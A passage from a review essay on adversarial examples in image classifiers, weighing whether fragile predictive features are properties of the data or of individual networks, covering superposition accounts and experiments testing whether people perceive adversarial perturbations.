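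It is uncertain how much of this carries over to photographs, because the theorems concern networks that learn the shape of two Gaussian clouds. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, with two Gaussian classes, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered data after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, even one strong enough to make almost all the training data look mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10, so results for Gaussian data may not hold for real images.

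### Is vulnerability a "human" phenomenon?

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a fundamentally human phenomenon. Classifiers are trained to predict labels, so a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". We call some predictive features fragile because they can be altered by changes that we have chosen to count as small.

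A companion blog post, also called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, illustrates the point with a parable. The Nets, an alien species on the planet Erm, can see only small pixelated images, which mean nothing to them and which they must sort into ten arbitrary categories. They get very good at spotting telltale patterns. One day they find a human paper with a figure in which someone adds a pattern to an image of a 2. The Nets know the pattern as a sure sign of a 4, so to them the result is obviously a 4, and they cannot understand why the paper treats the two images as the same.

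Part of the claim is true by definition, because whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on $\Delta$, which people choose. Suppose we recorded the second coordinate in the two-coordinate example in units a tenth of the size. Its means would then be ±1 and its standard deviation 0.5, just like the first. The best classifier would label every point as before, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 could no longer reverse either coordinate, even though only the units had changed.

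Researchers discovered that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that small perturbations can reverse, and that networks rely more on these patterns than on visible ones. Neither finding was true by definition, and together they make the parable apt. Without the relabelled sets, we could not have ruled out that the Nets were wrong to trust their patterns.

The claim about people goes further than the evidence. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, and the blog post reasons that people can be expected to rely solely on robust features, because researchers consider only perturbations that leave human classification unchanged. But they tested no people, and an unchanged label does not show that someone's visual system failed to register the altered pattern. The patterns may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are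 Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that relied too heavily on whiskers would be easy to fool, but it would be using a feature people recognise and giving it more weight than they do.

Networks' errors on random noise cast doubt on another implication of the word "human", that the fault lies only in our preferences. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that a network's errors on adversarial examples and on randomly corrupted images are two forms of one phenomenon. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why networks are so sensitive to noise, and that noise may cause errors by drowning out non-robust features. They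 may well be right, but their explanation counts against the parable, in which the Nets never have to classify anything outside their one collection of images. Cameras produce grainy pictures regardless of what people consider similar, and a network that has learned patterns which grain wipes out will mislabel real photographs of dogs.

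## Perturbations that fool one network and teach others nothing

The relabelled sets show that ordinary attacks add patterns that predict labels, but an attack can fool a network without adding such patterns. Nakkiran showed this in a 2019 comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, published in the online journal *Distill*. His perturbations fooled one network 98.6% of the time but led a freshly trained network to the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time. When he trained a network on the altered pictures, it learned nothing useful about real photographs.

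This affects what adversarial examples can show about similarity. A pattern that predicts labels on photographs is a property of the data, and any sufficiently sensitive observer could in principle use it. If only networks trained in a particular way pick up the pattern, their sensitivity to it depends partly on the learner. A weakness found in one network, but not in others trained on the same photographs from different random starts, is a property of that network's weights. It would be odd to say that neural networks in general find two images dissimilar if one of those other networks treats them as alike.

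### An attack that spares other networks

Nakkiran suspected that ordinary attacks incidentally add real features of the target class to the picture. To make a network call a dog an aeroplane, for example, an attack might turn the picture slightly bluer, because photographs of aeroplanes usually have sky in them. Other networks use the same feature, so the perturbation fools them too.

To remove such clues, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, $f$, and ten more networks of the same design, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from fresh random starts. He then searched within the budget for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

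$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

where $t$ is the wrong label he wanted and $y$ is the correct one. The first term falls as the target network moves towards the wrong label. The second rises if the other ten stop giving the right one, so the search favours changes that only the target reacts to. For the transfer test he used a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search.

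He also repeated the relabelling experiment with deterministic targets. The table's last two columns show how a new network, trained on those pictures, labelled ordinary test photographs.

| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Trained network gives true label | Trained network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
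| Penalised, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Penalised, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network trained on the penalised pictures scored 2.5%, well below chance. The perturbations gave it nothing to learn from, so it learned only the visible rule and classified real dogs as frogs.

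These perturbations exploit properties of one trained network. They also seem plentiful, since the penalty lowered the attack's success rate by only about one percentage point. Nakkiran concluded that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how one looks for them, because the standard attack finds features even though bugs are also abundant.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the experiment and argued that it helps their case. They said that fixing bugs will not make the problem disappear as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. They had also predicted that perturbations that transfer well would be the ones networks can learn from. Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer well, and networks cannot learn from them. When Engstrom and colleagues added these perturbations to their plot of transfer against learning, the new point fell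 on the existing trend.

They also argued that if ordinary attacks leaked only a trace of the hidden patterns, a network trained on the relabelled pictures would mostly follow the visible content. In their own experiment it mostly followed the hidden patterns. But when Nakkiran tested ordinary attacks under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, his network followed the visible content more often, giving the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true one only 23.7%. Which of the two a network mostly follows evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training. In every version, though, ordinary perturbations raise accuracy well above chance and penalised ones do not.

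Nakkiran added a corollary. Suppose someone perturbs each training picture towards the next category but keeps its correct label. Every picture still looks correctly labelled. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on this set should call cats birds and dogs deer 43.7% of the time, the same rate that Ilyas and colleagues measured in their original experiment. Nakkiran deduced this from their result and did not test it separately.

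### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran also built a problem whose data contain no fragile pattern. Every image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and either all black (−1 in every pixel value) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. The label gives the colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white perfectly, even after any change of up to 0.9 per value.

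He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Shifting each value by 0.01, one two-hundredth of the distance from black to white, then flipped its answer on almost every test image.

The wrong labels are the likely cause. About a thousand squares are mislabelled, white as "black" or black as "white", and they look just like the correctly labelled squares around them. To match all the labels, the network must change its answer steeply over tiny distances. The pixel noise makes this possible, because without it all the white squares would be identical and no function could give them different labels. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was still robust.

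The network is fragile here because it was trained until it memorised the wrong labels. The data contained those errors but no predictive pattern that a small change could reverse. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and called the squares a neat demonstration of something theorists had already shown could happen. This result doesn't establish how much of the fragility of networks trained on photographs has the same cause, since few photograph collections have one label in ten wrong.

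### Is the definition empty?

In a side note, Nakkiran made the more basic objection that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all the data.

Given a robust feature $f$, we can define a twin $f'$ that equals $f$ on every natural photograph and $-f$ on every other image. The definition of usefulness averages over natural photographs only, so $f'$ is exactly as useful as $f$. If an attacker alters a few pixels so that the image is no longer a natural photograph, $f$ hardly changes, but $f'$ now equals $-f$ and so reverses its sign. By the definition, $f'$ is a useful, non-robust feature.

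The two functions are related much as green is to grue. They agree on every photograph anyone will ever take and differ only on images that someone has tampered with. If such functions count as features, then every dataset has non-robust features, and we learn nothing about photographs from the fact that they have them. The definition is informative only if we restrict it to functions that some family of networks would learn, and then it describes the learner as well as the data.

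The objection is right about the definition, but it weakens the experiments less. A network trained on the relabelled pictures learned to classify new photographs by using what the attack had changed, and that result does not depend on the definition. Engstrom and colleagues did not answer the point about twins directly. In reply to a similar complaint from Goh, they said that their framework was meant to describe and predict their experiments, and left a more precise definition to future research.

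Goh reached his complaint by looking for non-robust features in the simplest possible setting. He considered features that are weighted sums of pixel values, $a^\top x$, scaled to a variance of one. Under an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$, the robust usefulness of such a feature splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}}$$

The first part is ordinary usefulness. The second is how much of that usefulness an attacker can remove, and it is large when natural images hardly vary in the direction $a$. Goh then measured both parts for each of the directions in which CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs vary. No single direction was both useful and fragile. The directions that correspond to fine detail were fragile but nearly useless.

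Goh found two ways to build a useful, fragile feature. One was the kind of mixture already described, such as furriness plus a meaningless pixel statistic. The other was to add up many weak features. If 25 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label, their sum, with each sign chosen to point the right way, has a correlation of 0.5. Goh thought this second construction was closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The sum is a fact about the data, though none of the 25 features would be worth calling a pattern on its own. He noted that both constructions fit the definition equally well, although the experiment can distinguish them.

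### What the second network learns from the first

A network trained on relabelled pictures may instead succeed by copying the trained network that its labels came from, since those labels carry information about that network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that such copying works even without perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, which gave it 63.1% accuracy on test images, and had it label all 50,000 training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had got wrong, with their wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on ordinary test images.

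In a second experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label small pictures of clothes, so a dress might get the label "8". Another network, trained only on the clothes with these nonsensical labels, then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying features is what their hypothesis describes. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on those labels learns the same association, which holds often enough to help it classify new photographs.

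Their best evidence against Wallace's reading comes from Nakkiran. In his penalised set, too, every picture carries the label that the original network gives it, yet a network trained on those pictures recovers almost none of the original's ability. Labels from a trained network are therefore not enough to teach another network, and what the perturbation changed must also matter. Still, Wallace's results show that a network can learn from an absurd-looking training set by using clues that anyone can see, such as green grass, so such a set is not in itself evidence of hidden patterns.

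The relabelled set with random targets has this weakness, because robust features leak into it. Goh measured the leak with ten features from a robust linear classifier, which are simple enough to prove robust by calculation. They gave 23.5% accuracy, which he compared with a total of 88%. But Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for the random set on CIFAR-10, and 88% is close to their figure for restricted ImageNet. The leaked features therefore probably explain a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison implies. Even that share is a minimum, because a deep robust network might have extracted more. So the case for hidden patterns rests mainly on the deterministic set, where he found no leak.

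Another of the *Distill* comments offered evidence that involves no attack and no first network. It described networks that learned to classify photographs from their high-frequency component alone, which is the finest detail left after a filter removes all the broad shapes and shading. The filtered images look plain grey to people, but the networks labelled half of ImageNet's photographs correctly from them. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another example of useful patterns that people find incomprehensible. It is arguably the cleanest demonstration that the data contain such patterns, because the filter is a fixed formula that does not depend on any network. It does not show that attacks exploit the same patterns.

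*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports non-robust features in medical scans too, so they are not an accident of how people collected CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks there. This can happen because a pattern that predicts the label on average can still indicate the wrong label for a particular photograph.

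### Networks that learn without labels

If the hidden patterns are in the photographs themselves, any good learner might be expected to find them. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), using three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one picture as the same. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

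They used the copying procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to make two versions of CIFAR-10, one with the features of a robust network and one with those of a standard network. They trained networks on each version with each method, then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' internal features to measure how well those features predicted the labels. To compare methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images.

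By this measure, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every method. Non-robust features did well under ordinary supervised training but fell to 0.433 under contrastive learning and to 0.307 under the method where they scored lowest. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of learning. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures and that a network learns to associate with a label.

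Part of the result may come from the test itself. In the non-robust version of the data, a picture might show a horse but carry the faint hidden features of a ship and the label "ship". Training without labels gives a network little incentive to keep those features. A network trained to fill in missing patches, for example, reduces its error far more by reconstructing the horse. A low score may therefore mean only that the method did not pick up a faint pattern that was present in the data.

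The results of Li and colleagues' attacks on ordinary networks are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples made for one supervised network transferred well to supervised networks of quite different designs, but poorly to a network of the same design trained by another method. Transfer therefore depended much more on what a network was trained to do than on how it was built. This means the patterns that attacks exploit depend at least partly on the network. The photographs may contain many faint regularities, and the training task determines which of them a network becomes sensitive to.

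If that is right, it also limits the claim about similarity. Most of the evidence that networks share a similarity structure different from ours comes from networks trained to assign labels, and the similarity structures of two networks trained for different tasks may differ from each other nearly as much as they differ from ours.

### Whether hidden patterns are parts of visible ones

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tested its hypothesis about noses and whiskers by combining two of the earlier experiments. The researchers trained networks on pictures relabelled so that only hidden patterns were useful, then tested the networks on pictures made to carry only a robust network's features. If hidden and visible patterns were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

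Networks trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23% on these pictures for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The networks trained with deterministic targets are the better test because of the leak that Goh found. Visible features should push their scores below chance, but they scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 21.8% and 24.4% on a nine-category version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%. These figures leave out the pictures made with a standard network for comparison.

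The margin is small on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The ImageNet result suggests that some hidden patterns occur together with visible ones because the hidden patterns are parts of the visible ones. The hidden patterns would then be facts about the data, and less foreign than the static-like perturbations suggest. The test assumes that pictures made with a robust network carry only robust features, which Crawford and colleagues later found reason to doubt. But their own explanation is much the same, that robust features have non-robust ones as parts.

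In a second finding from the 2021 paper, a standard network scored only 58.3% on pictures that carried the features of another standard network of the same design, but 79.9% on pictures made with a very slightly robust network, trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1/16. Standard networks thus seem to recognize the features of a slightly robust network better than those of other standard networks. The paper's explanation is that many small details in the data predict "dog" equally well, and each standard network relies on its own selection of them, while the whole dog is common to all the networks. Targeted attacks also transferred far better when they were made with a slightly robust network, which fits this explanation.

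### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can deliberately find weaknesses specific to one network. Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks exploit such weaknesses even though they aren't designed to. They trained four siblings of the attacked network, alike except for their random starts, and compared the siblings' average output before and after each successful attack. They divided the change by the typical difference in output between natural photographs from the two categories concerned. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the siblings' output as much as, say, replacing a photograph of a frog with one of a dog typically would. A score near 0 means that the output barely changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

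The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Standard network | Network trained for flatness | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on a standard network changes something that its sibling networks also respond to. Bugs dominate only when the budget is very small, and at 1/255 the standard network still labels 66.5% of images correctly. This is probably because bugs need smaller changes, while the gradient leads towards shared patterns as soon as the budget allows them.

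The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs, but the average change needed to exploit shared patterns stayed at 0.013 per pixel value. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051. Sharpness-aware minimisation worked on one kind of adversarial example but not the other, which suggests that the two kinds have different causes.

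Bugs also stop working more easily when the image is altered. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial images, as they had done with the training images. The attacked network kept the wrong label for 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images but only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's penalty, and it returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the penalty images. A real feature of frogs should still be there after the image is flipped, and most ordinary perturbations do keep working after such changes.

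The scores identify bugs more reliably than features. If a change does not affect sibling networks, it probably does not involve a pattern that all of them learned from the same photographs. But siblings may share a response for reasons other than a predictive pattern, and Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum. They repeated Nakkiran's relabelling experiment and found that a new network learns almost nothing from perturbations that do not affect siblings (7.8% accuracy with deterministic targets). This links low scores, at least the most extreme ones, to the absence of predictive patterns.

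### Features that share neurons

Superposition offers a reason why siblings might share a weakness that is not a predictive pattern. Suppose a network stores feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ in one of its layers, and the feature is present with strength $a_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from features whose directions overlap with that of $j$. It stays small on natural images because few features are present at once, but an attacker can make it large by adding a little of many features. If $j$ is absent and a hundred features each overlap with it by 0.2, adding 0.05 of each raises the reading of $j$ by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, as much as if $j$ were fully present.

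*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tested this in toy networks that store 100 features in 20 units. The more features a network packed into each unit, the more vulnerable it was to attack, with a correlation of about 0.99 in one version of the experiment. Adversarial training reduced both the packing and the vulnerability. For real networks, the paper had to use indirect measures. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few separate features, made smaller errors on robust ResNet-18s than on standard ones. In the last stage of the standard network, images altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images did.

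The paper also tries to explain the relabelled sets by suggesting that perturbations encode interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in themselves. It does not test this explanation, which is hard to assess without an experiment that separates such combinations from ordinary predictive patterns.

Adversarial training might reduce superposition by making a network drop non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this on toy data with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 faint features at every setting, including two at which standard networks dropped none. This connects the superposition account to that of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's design made the result more likely. The strong features were thirty times as large as the faint ones, and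 the networks only had to reproduce their input, so dropping a faint feature increased their error very little.

The link between superposition and vulnerability is less regular in larger networks. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measured superposition by estimating how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference, then dividing this by the number it has. Adversarial training lowered this ratio when the task was hard or the network small. When the task was easy and the network had room to spare, it raised the ratio but still made the network more robust. The amount of superposition therefore cannot be the whole explanation for vulnerability, although its arrangement might matter.

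Stevinson and colleagues studied the arrangement directly in vision transformers, a common design for image classifiers. They forced each network's features through a narrow layer just before the output and tested whether the overlaps in that layer predicted an attack's effects. An attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted. Over many attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each category. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights squeezed the features into fewer effective dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

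So interference explains attacks well when a network is short of space for its features, but it poorly explains why networks with room to spare are also easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that their tests on real images examine only overlaps between categories in the output layer, not the features the network uses in earlier layers.

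Stevinson and colleagues' account changes what it means to call a feature non-robust. One network could store a feature in its own direction, where other features cannot disturb it, while another could store it in a direction that overlaps with many others. They point out that the same feature would be robust in the first network and fragile in the second. The feature's power to predict labels would still be a property of the photographs, but its fragility would depend on how the network stores it. Correlations in the data can determine this almost completely, or it can depend on the random starting point of training.

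## People asked to judge adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues tested only networks, but other researchers have tested people. Some asked people to guess the label a network gave to a strange image, and others measured whether a faint perturbation swayed people's own judgements. In both kinds of test, people's responses agree with the networks' more than the early literature on adversarial examples suggests, but it is much less clear that people see what the networks detect.

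### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. They then showed people pictures that had led to such answers and asked them to guess the machine's answer. About half of the experiments used fooling images, which are patterns that a program evolved from scratch, rather than from photographs, until a network gave them a confident label. AlexNet, for example, labelled a round golden blob "bagel".

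In the first experiment, people saw 48 of these patterns, each with two labels to choose from: AlexNet's label for that pattern and one taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder by replacing the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel", or by offering all 48 labels at once. In one version, they asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine. They also tried patterns that look like television static, handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects, such as an orange whose surface texture made a network label it a power drill.

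Each experiment began with 200 people, or 400 for the rendered objects. The table gives the share of people, and of images, whose agreement with the network was above chance, as Zhou and Firestone reported it. The average agreement comes from Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), who calculated it from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images and choices | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
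|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Nonsense patterns, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static, match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
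| Altered digits, 9 possible answers | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, 2 labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, 2 labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

When people chose from 48 labels, 88% scored above chance, but on average they matched the network on only a tenth of the images. Random guessing gives an average of one match in 48, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would pass this test. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on even half of the images. The first experiment's result is more robust. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post, counts only people whose own scores are statistically distinguishable from guessing, and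 finds that 81.2% beat chance instead of 98%.

Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues before publication and defended his original measure in comments that the journal published alongside it. The researchers who first made the nonsense patterns had described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and he and Zhou had set out to refute that description. He compared it to calling a diet totally ineffective, which would be false if 95% of dieters lost weight, however little each of them lost. This defence is fair, and the averages in the table are also all above chance. But to judge how similarly people and networks see, we also need to know how far above chance their agreement is.

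The averages depend heavily on the type of image. Agreement was high for photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, but the creators of that attack had already noticed that some of the patches look like miniature versions of the target. Agreement was only five percentage points above chance for the digits, which people could already read before the attack altered them.

### Surface cues

Dujmović and colleagues thought people were mostly making educated guesses. A few patterns, such as one labelled "chain-link fence", clearly showed the object the network had named. Others shared a colour or a repeated shape with the object, like the rows of rectangles in the pattern labelled "computer keyboard". When people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with the network at or below chance level for 21 of the 48 patterns. People's most common answer differed from the network's for at least three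 quarters of the patterns.

To test their explanation, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and varied the wrong labels people could choose from. When three wrong labels were drawn at random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the chance rate of 25%. The researchers then picked wrong labels for objects that shared the pattern's most obvious features. For a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, which is only just statistically above chance.

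Firestone objected that the researchers, being human, could easily pick wrong labels that look right to other humans. He and Zhou had never claimed that people would choose the network's label first out of a thousand. People evidently responded to the orange curve, and the network may have too, but for people the curve fits several labels about equally well, whereas the network almost ruled out all but one. Given his objection, the experiment shows only that the cues people used do not single out the network's answer, and people and networks may still share some cues.

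How often people agree with the network also depends on which image they see. The program that evolved the patterns had produced five versions for each category, such as penguin. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which version looked most like the category and which looked least like it. New groups then chose labels for these patterns. They agreed with the network well above chance on the most lifelike versions and below chance on the least lifelike, although the network was equally confident about both. If people and the network used the same features to recognise penguins, people should have agreed with it about as often on one version as on the other.

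People found no usable cues in some images. Their agreement with a network trained on handwritten digits was at chance level for static-like patterns evolved for that network. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static by running a gradient attack on random pixels until AlexNet or a ResNet-18 gave a chosen ImageNet label more than 99% confidence. They showed people three of these images together with ordinary photographs of the target category, and asked which image matched. People did no better than chance overall, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. Firestone accepted this result and called the experiment the paper's most interesting contribution, though he suspected that the limits of human eyesight might explain the result.

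The reviewers also objected that if an image that fools AlexNet does not fool other networks, people's failure to decipher it shows little about how people differ from networks in general. The published paper includes an experiment with 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People again chose the networks' label more often than chance when the wrong labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the wrong labels were competitive. The competitive labels were based on what 20 other people had said they saw in the patterns, so people were unlikely to choose the networks' label unless it matched what they saw spontaneously.

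A forced choice also cannot show whether people recognised something or just picked the least bad label. For this reason, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that gives people an extra button marked "Cannot tell". Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably did not recognise most of the patterns in the ordinary sense, but they point out that networks have no such button. A person can think a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. AlexNet has to give every image one of its thousand labels, and "bagel" may be the closest one for a golden blob.

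This defence works for blobs but not for the panda, because "panda" was among GoogLeNet's labels and the network had assigned it to the image before the perturbation.

### Brief glimpses

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image, even in a forced choice. They suggested that this might reflect the limits of our eyes and not the way we recognise objects. A network receives pixel values directly, while people look at a screen that may not display such a small change. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also fail when somebody changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, and anyone can see those changes. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that eyesight explains every difference, but it doesn't show how people would respond to faint perturbations if they could detect them.

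Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had already tried to get around the limits of the eye in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They attacked ten networks together, since a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to transfer to others, and perhaps to people. They added a layer in front of each network to blur the image as the human retina does, with more blur further from the centre of gaze, so the attack had to use changes that would survive the eye. They also set a large $\ell_\infty$ limit of 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the usual figure for CIFAR-10.

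Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns that cut short their processing of it. They then pressed a button to say whether the picture had shown a cat or a dog or, in other sessions, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. This kept the amount and texture of the noise the same, but the noise no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped noise changed the label given by networks that hadn't been used to create it less than 1.5% of the time.

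People made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the controls, by between 4 and 9 percentage points according to a later analysis of the same data. The perturbation might have caused these mistakes by making a cat look more like a dog, or just by making it look less like a cat. To distinguish these explanations, Elsayed and colleagues included trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb an aeroplane towards "dog", with a perturbation budget of 40, and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted animal or vegetable more than half the time in all three groups, which is difficult to explain by a loss of image quality.

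People could see these perturbations on the screen. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations broke up some edges, strengthened others and changed textures. In a later version with no time limit, people still mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from noise that hid useful parts of the picture.

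### Comparing two versions of one picture

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who included most of the same researchers, presented these data again as the first of five experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In the other four, they used smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. People saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and were asked which looked more like a cat. Two of the researchers, Elsayed and Mozer (2024), report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

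When people name a single picture, the evidence for an omelette overwhelms any trace of a cat. Comparing two versions avoids this problem because the omelette is in both, so even a slight trace of a cat can determine which one people choose.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Each judgement compares two amounts of evidence, and the difference between them varies randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. In the unaltered picture, the evidence for "omelette" exceeds the evidence for "cat" by 4, and the perturbation adds 0.05 to the evidence for "cat". Someone who names the picture will answer "cat" about 3.9 times in 100,000 instead of 3.2, a difference too small to measure in practice. Someone who compares two versions that differ by 0.05 will choose the more cat-like one 52% of the time instead of 50%, which several thousand trials can detect. Showing the picture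 only briefly also makes the effect easier to detect, because it reduces the difference in evidence between "omelette" and "cat". If that difference falls to 1, the perturbation raises the error rate from 15.9% to 17.1%.

Veerabadran and colleagues used six networks together to make the perturbations. The perturbations had to work even when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted, because people would view the pictures on different screens and from different distances. They limited the change in each pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The table uses cats as an example, but the experiments covered several categories.

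| Experiment | The two versions | Question | People | Shift from 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, perturbed to be more or less cat-like | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Something else, perturbed towards "cat", or with the same perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Something else, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? In other blocks, which is more like a truck? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

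In Experiment 2, people might have chosen the sharper picture because a sharper cat looks more like a cat. In Experiment 3, they might have chosen the adversarial versions because these looked more distorted than the flipped ones, although a separate control indicated that this was not the reason. Experiment 4 addresses both possibilities by showing people the same pair with two different questions. A general preference for sharp or distorted pictures would produce the same choice each time, but people's choices changed with the question. However, the question is a strange one to ask about an omelette, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

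The shift grew with the budget and appeared in every category tested. It was detectable even at a budget of 2, where people in Experiment 4 chose the targeted version on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. When people named a single picture instead, they made few errors even at a budget of 16. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) similarly found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that small perturbations made with standard networks, unlike those made with robust networks, barely change the categories people report.

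### Shape and texture

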